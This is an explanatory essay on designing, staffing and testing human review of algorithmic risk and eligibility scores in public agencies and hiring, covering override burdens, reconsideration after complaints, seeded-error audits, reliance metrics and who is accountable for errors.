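Suppose a reviewer thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p. Let h be the harm she expects from a wrong decision, and k the burden of an override, such as filling in a form and having an awkward conversation with her manager. If she agrees, the expected harm is p × h. If she overrides, it is (1 − p) × h, plus the burden k. She will therefore override only when p is above 1/2 + k/(2h). With no burden, the threshold is 50%. If the burden is 40% as bad as a wrong decision, the threshold rises to 70%. When she then puts the chance of a mistake between 50% and 70%, she will let the recommendation stand even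 though she thinks it is probably wrong.

Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this burden. Half of their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure, but had no extra step when they accepted it. This group rejected fewer figures than the others. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

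So a hurdle to overriding the score can be reasonable when overrides tend to do harm, as the bail judges' overrides did on average in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But an organisation that adds one should admit that it has made the score the default, and shouldn't claim that its reviewers are as free to disagree with the score as to agree.

A fairer rule would require reviewers to write a sentence or two about the evidence for every refusal, whether or not the model recommended it. This makes approvals slightly easier than refusals, which the organisation may well want if wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals. At one minute each, reasons for 160 refusals a week would take less than three hours.

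Requiring a supervisor's approval makes it even harder to override a score. In Catalonia, officials who want to change a prisoner's score from the risk tool RisCanvi need a second person to validate the change. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The approval rule may not be the cause of this low disagreement rate, since the hotline workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also needed approval and still resisted wrong scores. Supervisors could instead review a random sample of both agreements and overrides, which would make neither one harder.

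### Reconsidering a decision after a complaint

Review before a decision can protect everyone, while reconsideration afterwards helps only people who complain. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 32 people a week and 6 of them complain. Even if reconsideration corrected all 6 refusals, the other 26 would stand.

The GDPR itself doesn't say how to judge the quality of a human review after an automated decision, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes. A sound procedure could work as follows.

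1. The organisation confirms the complaint and says when it will answer. If the decision could do lasting damage in the meantime, for example by taking money from someone's wages, the organisation suspends it.
2. A manager assigns a new reviewer who took no part in the decision, doesn't report to the person who made it, and has the authority to reverse it.
3. The complainant sees the data that the organisation used about her, points out mistakes and adds evidence.
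4. Staff correct any wrong data at the source. If the score still matters, they run the model again.
5. The new reviewer reads the full file and the complaint, and records a view before looking at the scores or the first reviewer's reasons.
6. She then compares her view with both and decides what the right outcome is. She doesn't merely ask whether the first decision was reasonable.
7. The organisation sends a reasoned answer that deals with each of the complainant's points, explains what part the score played and says where she can appeal.
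8. If the complaint revealed a fault in the data or the model, staff look for other people it affected, including those who never complained.

The new reviewer is worth the expense because people rarely reverse their own decisions, as the radiologists showed. Correcting the data matters just as much, but if the corrected score is still below the cut-off, the reviewer should ask whether the applicant can do the job anyway.

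Colorado allows 45 days for completing a human review, but an employer may fill the job well before then. Employers could let rejected applicants object before interviews begin, though this would slow the recruitment round.

### Paying for the hours

Suppose an agency handles 400 cases a week, and a trial shows that a careful review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing every case would take 80 hours a week, or two people spending 40 hours each on nothing else. The agency probably needs three people to allow for training, meetings and holidays.

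If budget cuts halve the available hours from 80 to 40, each of the 400 cases gets 6 minutes instead of 12. If reading a file takes 8 minutes, reviewers can't finish it in that time, even though the policy still requires a human to decide. They can review 200 files properly and approve the recommendations on the other 200 without reading the files, or skim all 400.

Haste also seems to increase the influence of the score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards an AI's, and this anchoring grew stronger under time pressure. More time doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once other differences were taken into account.

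With only 40 hours, the agency could review just the cases in which the score points to a refusal. If there are 160 of these, they take 32 hours at the full 12 minutes each. The model would then decide the other 240 cases alone. The agency should disclose this and accept it only if wrongful approvals do little harm. If the hours run out, any cases still awaiting review should wait instead of being decided automatically. The delay could hurt someone who needs a benefit, but managers would see the backlog and know that they had too few reviewers.

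The remaining 8 hours would cover 16 reconsiderations at half an hour each. But if one full-time employee works all 40 hours, nobody else at the agency can reconsider her decisions, so it would be better to employ two people part-time.

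## Testing whether the human review works

An agency that pays for 80 hours of review a week still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have had training and can stop the system. Or the auditor can test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them. The checklist is cheaper, but a review process could pass every item even if its reviewers approve everything.

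A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Before launch, the organisation writes down what share of errors reviewers must catch, what share of correct recommendations they may overturn, and what it will do if they fall short.
2. Reviewers judge a set of closed cases without the score, which shows how well they do unaided.
3. They judge other closed cases with the score, including some with deliberately wrong recommendations.
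4. Once the model is in use, second reviewers examine a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision.
5. Fictitious cases enter the normal queue at a low rate.
6. The organisation repeats the tests when the model, the staff or the caseload changes.

The first step matters because, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organisation without concrete standards can later defend almost any arrangement as the best one possible.

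### Why the override rate proves nothing

Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 (90%) | 10 (5%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 230 |

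Office A has a good model and attentive reviewers. Office B's reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their choices of which to override are no better than chance. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed it in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says this could reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgment. The 95% figure alone can't settle the question, because both offices in the table would produce it.

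### Measures that separate judgment from inattention

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate is the share of right ones that they override. An organisation needs to measure both, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate. If the two rates are about equal, as in Office B, the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

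A reviewer who makes the correct final decision might have reached it without the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two measures that address this by comparing the reviewer's first and final judgments. Relative AI reliance is how often the reviewer switched to the model's answer when she was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer when she was right at first and the model was wrong.

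Suppose a reviewer and a model initially disagree in 60 cases. The model is right in 40 of them, and the reviewer switches to its answer in 30 of those (75%). She is right in the other 20, but she keeps her answer in only 8 (40%). She ends with 38 correct decisions, compared with 20 if she had ignored the model and 40 if she had always followed it.

For numerical judgments, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves towards the model's answer. If a reviewer first estimates a risk at 40%, sees a score of 80% and settles on 60%, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The weight measures the score's influence, but not whether that influence helps. There is also no established good value for officials, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

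The organisation should calculate all these measures separately for each protected group, and separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Reviewers can override the model at the same rate for two groups and still protect one group less well. For example, a model might refuse 100 men and 100 women, with 10 of the men and 20 of the women refused wrongly. If reviewers correctly reverse 10 refusals in each group, they have caught all the errors affecting men but only half of those affecting women.

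### A test with 60 wrong recommendations

Before launch, an agency could give five reviewers 120 closed cases each. Of the 600 cases, 60 would carry a deliberately wrong recommendation and 540 a correct one. At 12 minutes a case, each reviewer would need 24 hours. If the reviewers caught 45 of the 60 wrong recommendations and overturned 27 of the 540 correct ones, they would have a catch rate of 75% and a wrongful override rate of 5%.

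With only 60 errors, chance can affect the result considerably. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%. If the agency required at least 60%, the reviewers passed, because the whole interval lies above that. If it required 70%, the test is inconclusive. The agency would need nearly 290 seeded errors to reduce the margin to about 5 percentage points either way.

The calculation also treats the 60 results as independent, which may be wrong. If four reviewers each caught 11 of their 12 errors and the fifth caught one, the total would still be 45. The 75% would then describe none of the reviewers, and the agency would have a problem with one person's work or training. The agency should look at individual results, though 12 cases are too few to rank people whose results are similar.

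Comparisons between groups are even less precise. If reviewers caught 25 of 30 errors affecting one group and 20 of 30 affecting another, the gap of 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With about 150 errors in each group, the margin of error on the gap would be around 10 points. A small agency may have to combine several rounds of testing to get that many.

The result depends heavily on how the agency chooses the cases. It needs files whose right outcome is clear, for example because three experienced officials agreed on it without seeing the score or because an appeal settled it. Each file with a wrong recommendation must contain the evidence against it, because otherwise reviewers could catch the error only by luck. The errors should resemble those the model makes, including subtle ones, and some should favor the person while others disadvantage them. To test for bias, the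 agency can prepare two versions of a file that differ only in signs of the person's group, and give them to different reviewers.

Many hiring decisions have no clear right answer. Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that can't all hold at once. A seeded test can show whether a recruiter notices that the software missed five years of relevant experience, but not whether she is right to prefer one good candidate to another.

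So the 75% supports only the claim that these reviewers catch most errors of these kinds when they have 12 minutes and know they are being tested. It doesn't mean they will catch 75% of the model's errors in ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms*, a forensic science study, notes that people may behave differently in announced tests, which may inflate their accuracy.

The unaided results from step 2 help explain the misses. If reviewers get 90% of similar cases right without a score, the wrong recommendations are probably misleading them. The effect can be large. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the experimenters deliberately made the suggestion wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among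 very experienced ones.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

The organisation has to put fictitious cases into the normal queue to find out how reviewers behave when they don't know they are being tested. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and using the responses to measure screeners' performance.

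Houston's crime laboratory offers a closer model for office work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality team submitted 973 fake cases with invented names, birth dates and addresses between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The analysts' results were all satisfactory, but the tests still exposed weak procedures. In one case a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check.

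The team also kept its made-up cases out of real investigations. It arranged the fingerprint cases so that analysts would search only a local database, and a separate check kept the test DNA profiles out of the national database. It warned the police officers whose names it used, so that they wouldn't expose a test if an analyst called with a question.

A benefits agency or employer needs similar barriers. Its software should block any letter, payment or fraud referral in a fictitious case, without showing the reviewer that the case is fictitious. A fictitious applicant must not take an interview place, and staff should remove the case from official statistics and the model's training data. The organisation also has to add staff time so that real people don't wait longer.

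A test should never attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a real person's live case, because if the reviewer missed the error, the test would have caused the harm. Researchers learned a great deal from the faulty scores described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, but Allegheny County had not created that fault on purpose. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends simulating anomalies regularly, but only where they don't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance.

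Seeding can also change the performance it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained a T. Students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on those. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit applied mainly to targets like the extra ones. If this carries over to case files, reviewers at an agency that keeps seeding misread employment dates will get better mainly at spotting that kind of error.

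Houston aimed for tests equal to 5% of its monthly casework. For an agency with 400 cases a week, that would be 20 seeded cases a week, or 60 in three weeks. But if the agency's model normally makes 8 errors a week, reviewers would see 28 errors a week instead of 8. Spreading the same 60 cases over twelve weeks, at five a week, would disturb reviewers' habits less, but the agency would wait longer for the result.

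Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Houston gave analysts a gift card for each test they spotted and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. This produced useful reports but also made the analysts unusually alert to the programme.

### Withholding, varying and checking again

Seeded errors show whether reviewers can resist bad advice, but not how the score affects ordinary decisions. To measure that, the organisation can hide the score in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did. Comparing decisions made with and without the score also shows how many reviewers changed their minds, even if nobody recorded their first judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method. If 40% of reviewers disagree with a recommendation when they can't see it and only 10% disagree when they can, the advice changed the minds of about three quarters of those who would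 otherwise have disagreed.

Withholding the score is ethically acceptable when the organisation doesn't know which process is better and a competent person reads every file. It would be wrong to withhold a warning already known to prevent serious harm. Withholding the score may also be illegal, since some statutes, like Kentucky's, require officials to consider it. Reviewers who have used a model for years may have learned to judge cases as it does, so their decisions without it may not show what they would have done had it never existed.

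An organisation can instead vary the score at random within a safe range. When two equally sound models rate an applicant 5 and 7, the software can randomly pick which score to show, as the American university did in its admissions experiment. If reviewers approve 46% of applicants when they see the higher score and 40% when they see the lower one, the choice of model changes the approval rate by 6 percentage points.

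The range is safe only if neither score triggers an automatic outcome or crosses a cut-off. Inventing a score for a real person would be deceptive and hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. If a reviewer who was shown the lower score refuses an applicant, someone who has seen neither score should check the case before the refusal takes effect. The log must record which score the reviewer saw, because an applicant who asks what part the score played is entitled to an answer about her own case.

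Blind second review interferes least with real decisions. A second person judges the same file without knowing the score or the first decision. In Houston, firearms examiners completed 40 blind verifications, and in 8 the two examiners initially reached different conclusions. They resolved all 8 by discussion. Ordinary checking, in which the second examiner could read the first one's notes, might have hidden some of those differences.

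Blind review of 20 cases a week takes four hours at 12 minutes each. The organisation should select the cases before the decisions take effect, because the EDPS points out that sampling afterwards may find harm that has already happened. It should also sample high and low scores separately. The ICO warns that low scorers may get far less consideration, so a sample of only successful candidates would make the review look better than it is.

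Two reviewers can share a blind spot, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A second review also exposes sensitive information to another person, so the organisation should limit access to what the check requires. If the second review reveals a mistake, the organisation has to correct it, even if this spoils the experiment.

### Records and signs of failure

For each case, the organisation should record the model's version, the score and recommendation, when the reviewer saw them, which documents she opened, her first and final judgments, her reasons and the time she took. It should also record any later complaint and its result. The organisation can keep data on protected groups in a separate file that reviewers can't see. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons and to write a test plan that sets the sample size,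 the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. How long to keep the records depends on the applicable law.

Very short review times are the easiest warning sign to spot. If a file takes 8 minutes to read and the typical review lasts 40 seconds, reviewers aren't reading most files in full. Long review times are only weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and more reviewers will do this if managers set targets for review time.

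Agreement should vary with the difficulty of the case. Reviewers might reasonably accept 98% of recommendations in clear cases, but if they also accept 98% near the cut-off, where the recommendations are least certain, they are probably not weighing the evidence.

Overrides that favour one group need investigation, though they may have an innocent explanation. If the model wrongly refuses more women than men, good reviewers will reverse more refusals of women. Comparing the catch rate and the false override rate across groups can distinguish these corrections from favouritism.

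Complaints can also reveal weak first reviews. Suppose reviewers change 2% of recommended refusals, but the agency later reverses 40% of the refusals that people complain about. Some gap is normal, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain and may bring new evidence. The agency should count the reversals based only on documents already in the file. A high count would mean that the first reviewers often missed evidence they had.

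The EDPS lists both error detection and override frequency as possible performance indicators, but override frequency should never become a target.

### Who answers for the errors

When a wrong decision becomes public, the reviewer's name is on it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in an automated system may take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

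One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, largely because the information they had was misleading. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, but headlines blamed human error.

People don't always blame the operator. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests a use for good records, which could show within days whether a reviewer had the time and information to catch an error.

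Elish's argument supports holding the deployer responsible for the whole arrangement, although she is writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The deployer chose the model, the cut-off, the caseload and how much effort it takes to disagree with the model, and it alone can test how these work together. A reviewer with 29 seconds for each application controls none of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. According to the EDPS, Australia's Robodebt staff were in a similar position because their targets rewarded the number of debt notices they processed rather than accuracy.

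The deployer's responsibility for errors doesn't excuse a reviewer who had enough time, training and evidence but ignored the file. The deployer can discipline her and still owe the applicant a remedy, so reviewers have a reason to be careful even when their employer takes the blame. Even if vendors cause many of the errors, a rejected applicant shouldn't have to work out which company was to blame before anyone corrects her case. The deployer should be able to recover its losses from a vendor that concealed a fault.

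The EDPS recommends that organisations do a root-cause analysis after each failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. If a reviewer failed to notice that a fraud alert was false, investigators should find out how many alerts she had that day and whether other reviewers missed similar errors.

### When to redesign, narrow or withdraw

An organisation should redesign the review when its staff can recognise errors but the way the review is set up stops them. If they judge well unaided but poorly after seeing the score, they could record their own judgment before seeing it and send cases where they disagree with the score to someone else. If they catch a smaller share of errors as the caseload rises, they need more time. If they miss errors even without a score and with plenty of time, the organisation has to improve their training or the evidence in the file.

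The measured rates also show whether review is worth having. If reviewers catch 75% of the model's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct decisions, and all errors are equally harmful, review helps only when the model is wrong in more than one case in 16. Below that error rate, the organisation should restrict overrides to specific kinds of evidence.

The model needs a narrower role when the errors reviewers miss are concentrated in cases that staff can identify in advance. If it misjudges people with career breaks, those applications can go to a recruiter without a score. If reviewers often miss wrongful refusals but wrongful approvals are rare and easy to correct, the model could approve cases and leave the rest to people who don't see its recommendation. An employer whose filter removes many good applicants should let recruiters see the whole pool.

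An organisation should withdraw a model when serious errors continue after a redesign, when the model disadvantages a protected group and the organisation cannot justify or correct this, or when the rule behind the model is unlawful. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm isn't ready for use. An organisation that cannot test a high-stakes model should not rely on it either, because it can't know whether its reviewers offer any protection.

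Somebody must have the authority to stop the system without fear of punishment, and the work has to continue afterwards. The ICO suggests keeping a manual alternative ready. The EDPS recommends testing staff periodically without the system's help, which would show whether they could still do the work if the organisation switched the system off.
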